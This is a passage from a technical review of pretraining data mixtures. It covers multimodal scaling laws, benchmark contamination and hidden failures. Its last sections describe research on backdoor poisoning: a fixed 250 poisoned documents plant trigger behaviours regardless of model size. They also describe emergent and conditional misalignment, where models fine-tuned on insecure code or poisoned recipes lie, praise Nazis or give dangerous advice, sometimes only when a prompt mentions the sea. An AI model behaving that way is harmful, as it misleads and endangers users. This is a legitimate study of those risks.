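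The researchers then compared captions from three sources. They used a language model to convert 100,000 samples of each kind of text into vectors, and measured how far the average caption was from the average web document. The cosine distance was 0.196 for the original web captions, 0.215 for captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock and 0.286 for new captions that a language model had written for the web images. Captions further from web text worsened the loss on text more, especially on the notes. The original and new web captions described images from the same collection, so a difference in pictures probably doesn't explain the gap between those two.

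This is good evidence against blaming pictures alone, but weaker evidence that captions do harm because of their distance from web text. The second claim rests on three caption sources, which also differ in length and style. The models' architecture may also have contributed, because text and image tokens passed through separate feed-forward layers, which hold a large part of the parameters. Video therefore didn't pass through the text layers, while captions shared them with web text.

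The runs with added data show that a model can learn from video without losing much of what it learns from a fixed amount of text. They don't show that video is a better use of compute than more text, because they processed twice as many tokens as the baseline.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of images more directly in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens of images with text. One model in each pair received the real images, and the other received blank padding of the same length instead. Everything else was identical, including the captions and the order of the data. The models used between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token.

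Blanking the images changed the loss on text-only documents by between −0.095% and +0.128%, averaging very close to zero. It raised the loss on words that accompanied images by 3.35% at the smallest compute budget in the fit and 8.09% at the largest. The content of the pictures therefore helped the model predict the text around them but made almost no difference to ordinary text. Both models trained on the captions and neither had to learn to generate images, so this comparison can't measure any harm from captions or from image generation.

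### A law with a direction for each effect

One modality may help another without getting any help in return. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, therefore estimated each direction separately. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, turning text, images and audio all into discrete tokens. Their law for the loss on modality m is

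L_m = E_m + A_m/(N_eff)^α_m + B_m/(D_eff)^β_m

N_eff = N exp(c_m(1 − h_m))

D_eff = U_m φ_m exp(Σ v_(k→m) h_k)

Here h_m is the mixture weight of modality m, U_m is its number of unique tokens, and φ_m is the value of all passes over them, in units of one fresh pass. The sum runs over the other modalities. A negative c_m means sharing the model leaves less capacity for modality m. A positive v_(k→m) means data from modality k works like extra data for m, and a negative value means it cancels some of m's data.

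| Source of the effect | On text | On vision | On audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Vision | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Audio | +0.146 | +0.130 | – |

If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, the weight of vision is about 0.091. Since exp(−0.558 × 0.091) is about 0.95, the text then counts as only about 950 billion tokens, a loss of about half a text token for each image token added.

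The coefficients for audio's effect on text and vision are both positive, but too uncertain to show that audio helps. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, audio's effect on text averaged 0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.37. They treat audio as neutral towards the other two modalities. Sharing a model with them hurts audio badly. At a mixture weight of 10%, audio gets the equivalent of 19% of the model's parameters under the fitted law, compared with 47% for vision and 66% for text.

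The coefficient for text's effect on vision combines two tasks. In half of the vision examples the caption followed the image, and in the other half it came first. Separate fits gave +0.400 for predicting captions from images and −0.716 for predicting images from captions, so text data helps a model describe images but interferes with generating them.

The interference with text is hard to see in the raw losses. In one set of runs, the researchers kept text at 100 billion tokens and divided another 50 billion between vision and audio. Reducing vision from 45 to 25 billion tokens left the text loss flat. According to the coefficients, this change should have made the text worth about 10% more, which would lower the data term by only 3% and the total loss by even less. The flat loss is consistent with the fit, but it suggests that the coefficient was estimated from very small differences. The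 vision data also always included captions, so the coefficient can't separate their effect from that of the pictures.

The law predicted eight of nine losses in three new runs to within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss when a text-only model continued training on a mixture with 20% text. That loss rose sharply and didn't settle, but a mixture with 80% text did not cause this problem.

### Repeating images and recordings

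The function φ has the same form as the formula for repeated text in the previous section. Its constant R*, which limits the total value of repeats, was about 15 for text. Khandelwal and colleagues found 1.76 for audio and 1.00 for vision. The table gives the value of each pass as a fraction of the value of a pass over fresh data.

| Pass | Text (R* = 15) | Audio | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 97% | 76% | 63% |
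| Third | 90% | 43% | 23% |
| Fifth | 79% | 14% | 3% |

In the larger models, five passes over 5 billion image tokens gave a higher loss than one pass over 15 billion different ones. Five passes over audio had roughly the same effect as training on 10 billion different tokens. In the smallest models, repeated and fresh images gave similar results, probably because these models lacked the capacity to use the extra variety.

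The type of model may explain some of the contrast with text. The figure for text came from dense models, and Khandelwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues in which mixture-of-experts models overfitted repeated text sooner than dense models. Without a fit for repeated text in the same models, it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the type of model and how much from the type of data.

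The researchers conclude that passes beyond the second are rarely worth the compute, but their own example calls for more. For a 120-billion-parameter model with a budget of 15 trillion tokens, but only 1 trillion different image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens, the law gives an optimum of 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio if all three modalities matter equally. The extra passes over audio add little, but another pass over a scarce modality can still improve the average across modalities more than additional text would. The two-pass rule is therefore a reason to collect new images and recordings where possible, not a limit on repeats when no more are available. The example is also far beyond the sizes at which the researchers tested the law.

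### The compute needed to match a text-only model

A developer who wants a multimodal model to be as good at text as a text-only one can train it for longer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much longer. Like the models in *More Than Seeing*, which has the same first two authors, theirs took in images as patches without any loss on them. Write r for the number of multimodal tokens per text token. For each ratio, they fitted the lowest text loss achieved at a given compute budget with

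L_text = E + (K_r/C_text)^β

C_text is the compute spent on text tokens. E and β are the same for all mixtures, so only K_r varies. Matching a text-only model takes K_r/K₀ times as much text compute and (1 + r)K_r/K₀ times as much total compute.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text compute needed (text-only model = 1) | Total compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 |
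| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 |

Total compute thus has to rise by about 5%, 10% and 17%. The middle column also shows that with the highest share of multimodal data, the model needs about 10% less text compute to reach the same loss on text, so the added data partly replaces text. It is an inefficient replacement, since saving that 10% takes multimodal compute equal to 27% of the text-only budget.

These figures are based on the assumptions that one curve fits every mixture and that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. A model of fixed size might not recover the whole loss. With text held at 250 billion tokens, average accuracy on 16 text tests was about the same at every ratio.

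Multimodal training did improve spatial reasoning on text-only questions. Models trained with the highest ratio of multimodal data did better at written puzzles about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with model size. *More Than Seeing* compared training on real images with training on blank ones, and its results suggest that the images' content explains some of this gain. Its largest model did better on written tests of localisation, navigation and planning when trained on real images, though gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent.

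### What only paired examples can teach

All these laws include the amount of each modality a model sees, but not how often images and text are paired. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) varied the number of pairs while keeping the amount of each modality fixed. In one task, a model received images of four digits and recordings of four spoken digits. The correct answer had four digits, of which one appeared only in the images, one only in the audio and one in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one pictured and one spoken digit, so neither modality alone gave any clue to it.

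Unpaired examples helped with the first three digits but never with the sum. Paired examples helped with the sum only after the model had seen about 2,900 different pairs and 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. When the pairs came first in training, the model learned the sum and later forgot it. When they came last, the loss on the sum fell by 0.15, compared with 0.60 when pairs and unpaired examples were mixed throughout.

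Ma and Narayanan therefore split the part of the loss that depends on data into four power laws, one for information shared by both modalities, two for information unique to one or the other, and one for information that only the combination provides. Across their experiments, the resulting law had an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for earlier laws extended to include pairing. The tasks were small classification problems, so the thresholds are weak evidence about pretraining a large model.

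The basic result agrees with the larger experiments, however. Tong and colleagues found captioned images essential for answering questions about pictures and for generating them. Once a model had some paired data, other kinds helped too. Training on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video gave better answers than training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. A developer who wants these abilities therefore can't train only on text and silent video, but can choose captions that do less harm.

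### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How images enter | Effect on the loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Separate image loss, mostly separate layers | Video harmless on web text, captioned images harmful |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Discrete tokens, shared experts | Each image token cancels about half a text token |
| Wu and colleagues, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Patches without a loss | Less text compute needed, more compute in total |
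| Wu and colleagues, *More Than Seeing* | Patches without a loss | No effect from the content of the images |

Differences in the loss are one likely reason for the disagreement. A model that predicts discrete image tokens must use capacity on colours and textures that don't help with text, while a model with no loss on images can ignore them. This could explain why only Khandelwal and colleagues found that vision data generally harms text performance. Their separate fits for describing and generating images are consistent with this explanation, although those fits measured the effect of text on vision, not of vision on text.

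The loss can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues also trained their models to generate images and found that adding video didn't harm performance on web text. Their separate feed-forward layers probably helped, since switching to these from shared ones lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. In their mixture-of-experts model, many of the 256 experts came to specialise in text or vision. The models of Khandelwal and colleagues, which had 16 selectable experts plus one that was always in use, showed no such division. The mixture-of-experts architecture didn't entirely close the gap with text-only training, though. At 10²¹ FLOP, Tong and colleagues' joint model had a perplexity of 12.3 on web text, compared with 12.0 for a text-only model.

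The studies also differ on whether the text that comes with images is harmful. In the two papers by Wu and colleagues, multimodal data reduced the text compute needed, but blanking the images did not change the loss on text. If the results carry over from one paper to the other, the benefit must have come from the accompanying text. The data used by Wu and colleagues included web documents with pictures among the paragraphs, which are closer to ordinary prose than captions are. Multimodal tokens also made up at most 23% of their mixtures, compared with half in the main experiments of Tong and colleagues. Both differences are consistent with the harm coming from large amounts of text unlike the test text.

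Researchers also disagree about how much image data a larger model needs. In the mixture-of-experts models of Tong and colleagues, the best number of image tokens grew with compute to the power 0.64 and the best number of text tokens to the power 0.59. Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 for both. Tong's exponents imply that a model 100 times as large would need about five times as many image tokens per text token, while Khandelwal's imply that the ratio would stay the same.

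## How a good average can hide a failure

When a developer changes a mixture, the average loss can fall while the loss on one source rises, and the smaller the source, the harder this is to notice. Suppose a source has a weight of 0.01 and its loss rises by 0.5. On that source, the model now typically gives the correct next token only about 61% of the probability it gave before (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), a severe decline. But this raises the average loss over the mixture by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and training twice on the same mixture with different random seeds can produce a difference of that size. If the loss on every other source falls by 0.006, the average loss still falls.

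An average over many tests can hide a bad result on one of them. Scores may also be too high because the model trained on the test questions. Two models may score alike because the developer tested them before the stage of training that makes them differ.

### Averages over sources and tasks

Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from seven sources, including C4, a cleaned web collection. They used mixture weights from several methods and measured the models' perplexity on each source and their accuracy on ten tests of question answering, reading and common sense.

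| How the mixture was chosen | Perplexity, average of sources | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Accuracy, average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.09 | 17.62 | 8.89 | 35.9% |
| Natural shares | 8.45 | 15.72 | 10.67 | 37.0% |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 17.08 | 8.09 | 36.4% |
| Mixing law of Ye and colleagues | 8.48 | 17.00 | 13.02 | 35.3% |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the sources | 8.04 | 16.93 | 8.24 | 35.2% |
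| Lowest predicted loss on four other tests | 10.44 | – | – | 38.2% |

The weights from the mixing law gave the lowest perplexity on arXiv papers, but the loss on Wikipedia was 0.38 higher than with equal weights. The average loss was only 0.05 higher, even though Wikipedia counted for a seventh of it. If Wikipedia had counted for 1%, its decline would have added less than 0.004. (Belenki and colleagues reused weights that others had published for different setups, so the table isn't a fair contest between methods.)

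An average over tasks can also hide declines on some of them. Ettinger and colleagues compared the mixture of web topics they had chosen for Olmo 3 with the topics' natural proportions, using 1-billion-parameter models evaluated on 54 tasks. They measured loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, which is the loss in bits divided by the answer's length in bytes. The chosen mixture improved the average by 0.056 and the most improved task by 0.209, but it made 13 tasks worse, none by more than 0.035. For a 20-byte answer, a rise of 0.035 lowers the probability of the correct answer by about 38%, while the average improvement roughly doubles it. These declines are modest and some may be noise, but the average does not show them. The results come from small test models trained on web text, so the released Olmo 3 may be weak on different tasks.

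Developers have good reason to average test scores, because single tests are noisy. Ettinger and colleagues measured the noise on 50 late checkpoints of an earlier model and dropped some tests altogether. These included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. The team kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program does, but left it out of the average because it would have added too much noise. Dropping a noisy test makes the average more reliable, but the developer may then stop measuring an ability that no other test covers.

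Quality filtering provides the clearest example of a hidden failure. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens selected in different ways.

| Selection | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 57.5 | 71.3 | 30.3 | 51.6 |
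| Pages with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores | 56.0 | 69.9 | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| The same filter, with chosen shares of topics and formats | 62.5 | 73.3 | 34.2 | 56.2 |

The filter raised the average score by 2.6 points, but on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, the model scored 1.5 points lower than it did with random pages. It also did worse on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Small trial runs suggested that tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion improve HellaSwag scores, while science and history pages improve scores on MMLU, the broad exam. Wettig and colleagues therefore first set the share of each topic and format, then applied the filter within each. This raised the HellaSwag score to five points above the score with random pages.

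They had chosen those shares using other questions from HellaSwag and MMLU, so the recovery shows only that a developer can repair such a failure after noticing it. PIQA also recovered, although it was not a target.

Much of the filter's benefit also came from the subjects and formats it selected. Random pages with the same mix of subjects and formats as the filtered text achieved 84% of the filter's average gain. But the filter raised perplexity on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7, a loss increase of 0.19, so a developer who looked only at loss would have rejected it.

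### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well on a test because it has memorised the answers. Test questions circulate on the web and can end up in training text, which researchers call contamination. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how many copies of a test in the training text it takes to distort a score. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, to web text. They then trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, which ranged from 34 to 344 million parameters. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02% of the largest model's training text.

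Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test problems scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum. But scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had not learned mathematics.

Loss on the test solutions reacted much earlier. With a single copy of the solutions in the training text, almost every model had a loss below 3.594, the estimated limit for uncontaminated models with unlimited compute. That limit is an extrapolation from five small models, so it may be wrong. But a developer who chooses mixtures by loss on test answers, as several methods described earlier do, could favour a contaminated source well before any score looked suspicious.

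Fewer copies are enough to distort multiple-choice scores. A worked solution can be hundreds of tokens long, and the model has to recall them in order, while a multiple-choice question requires only a slight preference for the right option. Scoring by comparison also exaggerated small preferences in the experiments on true and false solutions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, including copies of test questions. The table shows how much better the model did on those questions than on questions it had not seen.

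| Copies of each question | Advantage in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11 points |
| 12 | 25 points |
| 32 | 44 points |
| 144 | 51 points |

The advantage shrinks when training continues on fresh text. In a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the advantage at 144 copies was still statistically significant after much more training, but the advantage at intermediate numbers of copies was not.

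Contamination doesn't necessarily change the outcome of a comparison. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a search of DCLM, the heavily filtered web collection, for long word sequences that also occur in test questions. Of 36,934 questions, 161 had a match. Excluding those 161 increased a new filter's advantage over random selection from 3.11 to 3.16 points. But such a search can't rule out contamination because it misses reworded questions, which also raise scores, according to *Excess Separability* (2026).

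Another check is to make the model's answers more random. In their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues had models always choose the most probable next token. When they instead drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, scores roughly halved for models with at most 10 copies, but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A single wrong token can stop a model from continuing a memorised solution, and the model lacks the mathematical ability to work out the rest.

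The same team found an error in a widely used scoring program, which had accepted only about 70% of the test's reference solutions. A score can therefore be misleading for reasons unrelated to the training data.

### Differences that appear after further training

Even thorough testing can be done too early. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, using a different kind of data for each copy. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

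After fine-tuning, the models scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. This shows that they were similar partway through post-training, but not whether they were similar straight after pretraining.

The next step trained both versions on pairs of better and worse answers, but was not meant to make them safer. The web-text version's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety-text version's fell by 24.0. A separate experiment replaced this step with reinforcement learning on a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both versions learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the web-text version and 6.1 for the safety-text version. The tests after fine-tuning had shown no sign of either gap.

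The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further versions on the same safety text and filtered web text, one with the safety text last and the other with it first. The mixture weights for the whole run would be identical for both, but on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first.

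More refusals didn't clearly make the model safer. The safety-text version also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful its answers were. The effect also depended on the relative size of the last stage. It was clear when the 500 million tokens amounted to 1% of the earlier training, but almost disappeared when they followed 4 trillion tokens (about 0.01%). Olmo 3's mid-training was about 1.7% as long as its pretraining, so by this measure a last stage can be large enough to produce the effect. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in much larger models.

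### Which summary to trust

Belenki and colleagues also checked how well different losses predict ability. They trained 510-million-parameter models on different mixtures and compared each model's losses with its average accuracy on the ten tests. A correlation of 1 in the table means that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranks them exactly from highest to lowest accuracy.

| Loss used to rank the models | Rank correlation with accuracy |
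|---|---|
| Average over four other tests | 0.84 |
| C4 web text | 0.77 |
| Common Crawl web text | 0.74 |
| Books | 0.57 |
| Average over all seven sources | 0.28 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 |
| Questions and answers from StackExchange | −0.09 |
| arXiv papers | −0.23 |
| Program code | −0.34 |

The average over sources is a poor guide because it gives web text no more weight than code or arXiv papers. In the earlier table, the mixture with the best source average had the lowest accuracy, and the one with by far the worst had the highest. The negative figure for code doesn't mean code is useless, since none of the ten tests involves programming and any extra code replaces other text.

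The results for web text agree with *RegMix*, where loss on web pages also predicted scores much better than loss on Wikipedia did. Loss on more than 85 of the 100 individual websites it examined correlated very strongly with loss on web text as a whole, so the result doesn't depend on a few educational sites. The *RegMix* tests don't include programming either, so a developer who wants a programming assistant should expect a different ranking.

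Loss on related tests was the best predictor, and the four tests Belenki and colleagues used to measure it were not among the ten they used for the final scores. However, a developer who wants a broader summary than loss on web text may need larger trial runs. Models with 70 million parameters could rank mixtures by loss on web text almost as well as models four times their size, but they were much less accurate when a ranking had to be right for the average over sources, the average over tests and the combination of both.

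Reporting the loss on every source would immediately reveal a failure like the one on Wikipedia. It would miss failures within a source, such as facts that a model doesn't learn because they fall below the critical share. A long list of losses is also hard to act on when many of them barely predict test scores.

A developer could instead report only the source with the highest loss, but that source may simply be the hardest to predict. C4 had the highest perplexity in every mixture for which Belenki and colleagues give separate figures. Judged on C4 alone, the mixing law did better than equal weights, with a perplexity of 17.00 against 17.62, despite its failure on Wikipedia. DoReMi avoids this problem by first subtracting the loss of a reference model. With the equal-weights model as the reference, the mixing law's largest excess loss is 0.38, on Wikipedia. However, the result depends on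 the choice of reference, and with hundreds of small sources the largest excess may just be noise.

Held-out tasks, which the developer never uses to choose the mixture, show whether an improvement extends beyond the tests that guided the choice. Ettinger and colleagues held out four, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning. A held-out task can still leak into the training text, and it measures only the abilities it was written for. Standard tests can miss misalignment entirely, as the next section describes.

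### What outsiders can check

An outsider can check only as much of this as the developer's releases allow. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published the full data collections, reconstructions of the mixtures used in training, and saved versions of the model from every stage. Anyone with enough computing power can work out the weight of each source, search the text for test questions, and track the loss on a single source through training. They can also apply different post-training to an early version of the model, which is the only way to find the kind of difference that Lu and colleagues describe. A sample mixture of about 150 billion tokens allows smaller experiments.

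Many other developers release a model's parameters but not its training data. Outsiders can measure the model's loss on any text they have, but they can't search the training data for leaked test questions or tell which sources were scarce in it. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this affects research on reinforcement learning. In some experiments on such models, meaningless rewards improved test scores as much as correct ones, probably because the mid-training data contained the tests.

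Some methods for detecting contamination need only the model. *Excess Separability* describes one that relies on the order of a benchmark's questions. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, so a clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence that the benchmark was in the training data. This method works only if the training data had the questions in that order, and it can't detect reworded copies.

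Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a secret mixture. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hayase and colleagues estimated the mixture of a private collection from the rules that a model's tokenizer uses to split text. Common words and word fragments get their own tokens, so the vocabulary reflects the text the developer used to build it. Such an estimate includes rough proportions of languages or kinds of text, but not how often the model saw each document or what it saw last.

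If a model is available only through a service that returns text without probabilities, outsiders can't calculate its loss or run the test based on question order. They can still reword questions, change the numbers in them and compare scores on individual tasks. They have to rely on what the company publishes for the source weights and the order of training.

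## Whether dilution makes harmful data harmless

Since tests can miss a failure, a developer might hope that sheer size protects a model instead. A pretraining corpus holds billions of documents, and few of them would teach a model to write unsafe code or give dangerous advice. The reassuring argument has three premises:

1. The harm a document does depends on its share of the training data.
2. In a huge corpus, the share of harmful documents is tiny.
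3. Standard tests would reveal any harm that remained.

If all three premises were true, adding ordinary text would be enough to make harmful data safe. The loss formula seems to support the first premise, because a source's errors count in proportion to its weight. In experiments, that premise holds for only some kinds of harm.

### When the number of documents matters more than their share

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular cue. Earlier research on planting backdoors in pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more of it. For a run of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

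In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of ordinary text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the runs ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for 72 models in all.

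The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to the cue. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the cue. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

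The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest. If the outcome had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. The tested counts were widely spaced, so the number required could still vary with model size between 100 and 250. That is a factor of 2.5 at most, while the amount of ordinary text grew more than twentyfold.

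Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra text. The runs at half and double length help to separate these effects because they changed the amount of text but not the model, and their results were still similar. Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Here the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, and its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

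The same pattern held in fine-tuning for a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones. Increasing the ordinary data a hundredfold had little effect on the attack's success.

The formula for inferring a source may explain why dilution fails here. A cue that almost never occurs in ordinary text can identify the poisoned documents even when their weight is tiny. If their weight is 0.00016% and the cue is a billion times more likely in them than elsewhere, seeing the cue raises the probability that the text comes from a poisoned document to 99.9%.

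A model can learn a rule from 250 poisoned documents, yet a model in the biography experiments failed to learn facts that had each appeared about 3,000 times. This is probably because every biography contained different facts, while all the poisoned documents followed the same simple rule. Learning such a rule takes very little capacity and improves many predictions in each document, so its marginal value can be high even when the documents are rare.

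These experiments don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished commercial model. The planted behaviours were simple, and more complex ones might need more examples. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Olmo 3's pretraining was about 23 times as long as their longest run.

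### When dilution does reduce the damage

Poisoned text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean web text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on various shares of poisoned text and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training length. One kind of poison contained random text and the other contained changes of language. In both cases, the damage approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

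Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. Halving the share halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2. The results of Ru and colleagues suggest that a is only slightly above 1 for random tokens, though this estimate is rough because it comes from two rounded figures.

Simple theories predict an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss on clean text is ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Suppose the loss on poisoned text is gθ, so that this text always pulls the parameter in the same direction. For a small share ε, training minimises approximately

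½hθ² + εgθ

The minimum is at θ = −εg/h, where the loss on clean text has risen by ε²g²/(2h). The parameter moves in proportion to the poisoned share, but the clean loss is flat around its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of the share. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for models with many parameters when the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions must fail in real training.

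In a simpler model, the exponent can be worked out exactly. Each training example provides information about one feature, and a few extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. Raising τ preserves more of the signal but lets a poisoned example do more damage.

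If the number of examples per feature stays fixed as the poisoned share shrinks, the damage has the form

Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²

The first term is the signal lost to the cap, and the second is the effect of the poison. They balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With very many examples per feature, the damage is instead proportional to

(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)²

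and the best cap gives an exponent of 2 − 2/q.

Whether poisoned examples do harm depends on how much clean data there is for the same feature. Suppose 1% of examples are poisoned. If each feature has two examples on average, about 2% of features get a poisoned example and have too little clean data to outweigh it. If each feature has 10,000 examples, about 100 are poisoned, but the 9,900 clean ones counteract them.

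| Case | Exponent | Reduction in damage when the poisoned share falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth losses around a clean minimum | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Extreme examples (q = 2), many examples per feature | 1 | 100-fold |
| Extreme examples (q = 2), few examples per feature | 0.5 | 10-fold |

Simulations confirmed the last two exponents. The connection to language models is less certain, because it depends on treating training time as the cap and on several assumptions about the shape of the loss.

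In the language models, both C and the exponent a changed during training, and by the end of each model's planned run, both were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at large poisoned shares, while a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. A larger model could therefore be more sensitive than a small one to a large share of poisoned data but less sensitive to a tiny share. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they caution that the law may not extend to arbitrarily small ones.

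Halder and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, because the two groups measured different kinds of harm. Halder and colleagues measured average performance on clean text, which a backdoor triggered by a rare cue would hardly affect, even if the model failed every time the cue appeared. Souly and colleagues measured behaviour when the cue was present.

When there are few examples per feature, lowering the poisoned share reduces the average damage because fewer features get a poisoned example. But the damage to a feature that does get one stays about the same. A backdoor is an extreme version of this, since ordinary text contains almost nothing about the cue and adding more ordinary text doesn't change that.

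### A tiny share of a huge corpus

The second premise, that harmful documents make up a tiny share of the corpus, may well be true of deliberately planted text, but a tiny share can still be many documents. If one in a million of the 9.7 billion web documents collected for Olmo 3 were harmful in the same way, there would be 9,700 of them. That is almost 40 times the number that produced a backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues trained.

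Filtering doesn't necessarily greatly reduce the number of harmful documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that some text planted on the web would get through crawling and curation into pretraining data.

Harmful data's share of the text on a topic can also matter more than its share of the whole corpus. A model's answer to a question about astronomy depends mostly on text about astronomy. In the search by Mohri and colleagues, about 6% of the relevant astronomy pages contradicted the correct answer. Adding a trillion tokens of recipes would lower those pages' share of the corpus but leave their share of the astronomy pages unchanged.

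How much dilution helps depends on whether the model can distinguish good text from bad. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, true and false statements looked alike, so adding true statements on the same subjects would have lowered the rate of false answers. If harmful text appears in a recognisable context of its own, a model can learn to behave badly only in that context, and harmless text from elsewhere does little to prevent this.

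### Harm that standard tests miss

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code presented without any warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This broad effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Researchers usually test for it with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world.

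Mixing in harmless examples seemed to prevent the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked only for prompts unlike the harmful examples. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, each included a poisonous ingredient. All the other recipes were safe.

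With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it scored as well as before on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to mention fish or the sea.

| Question to GPT-4o, trained on 20% harmful recipes | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing historical figures for a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
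| Making money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

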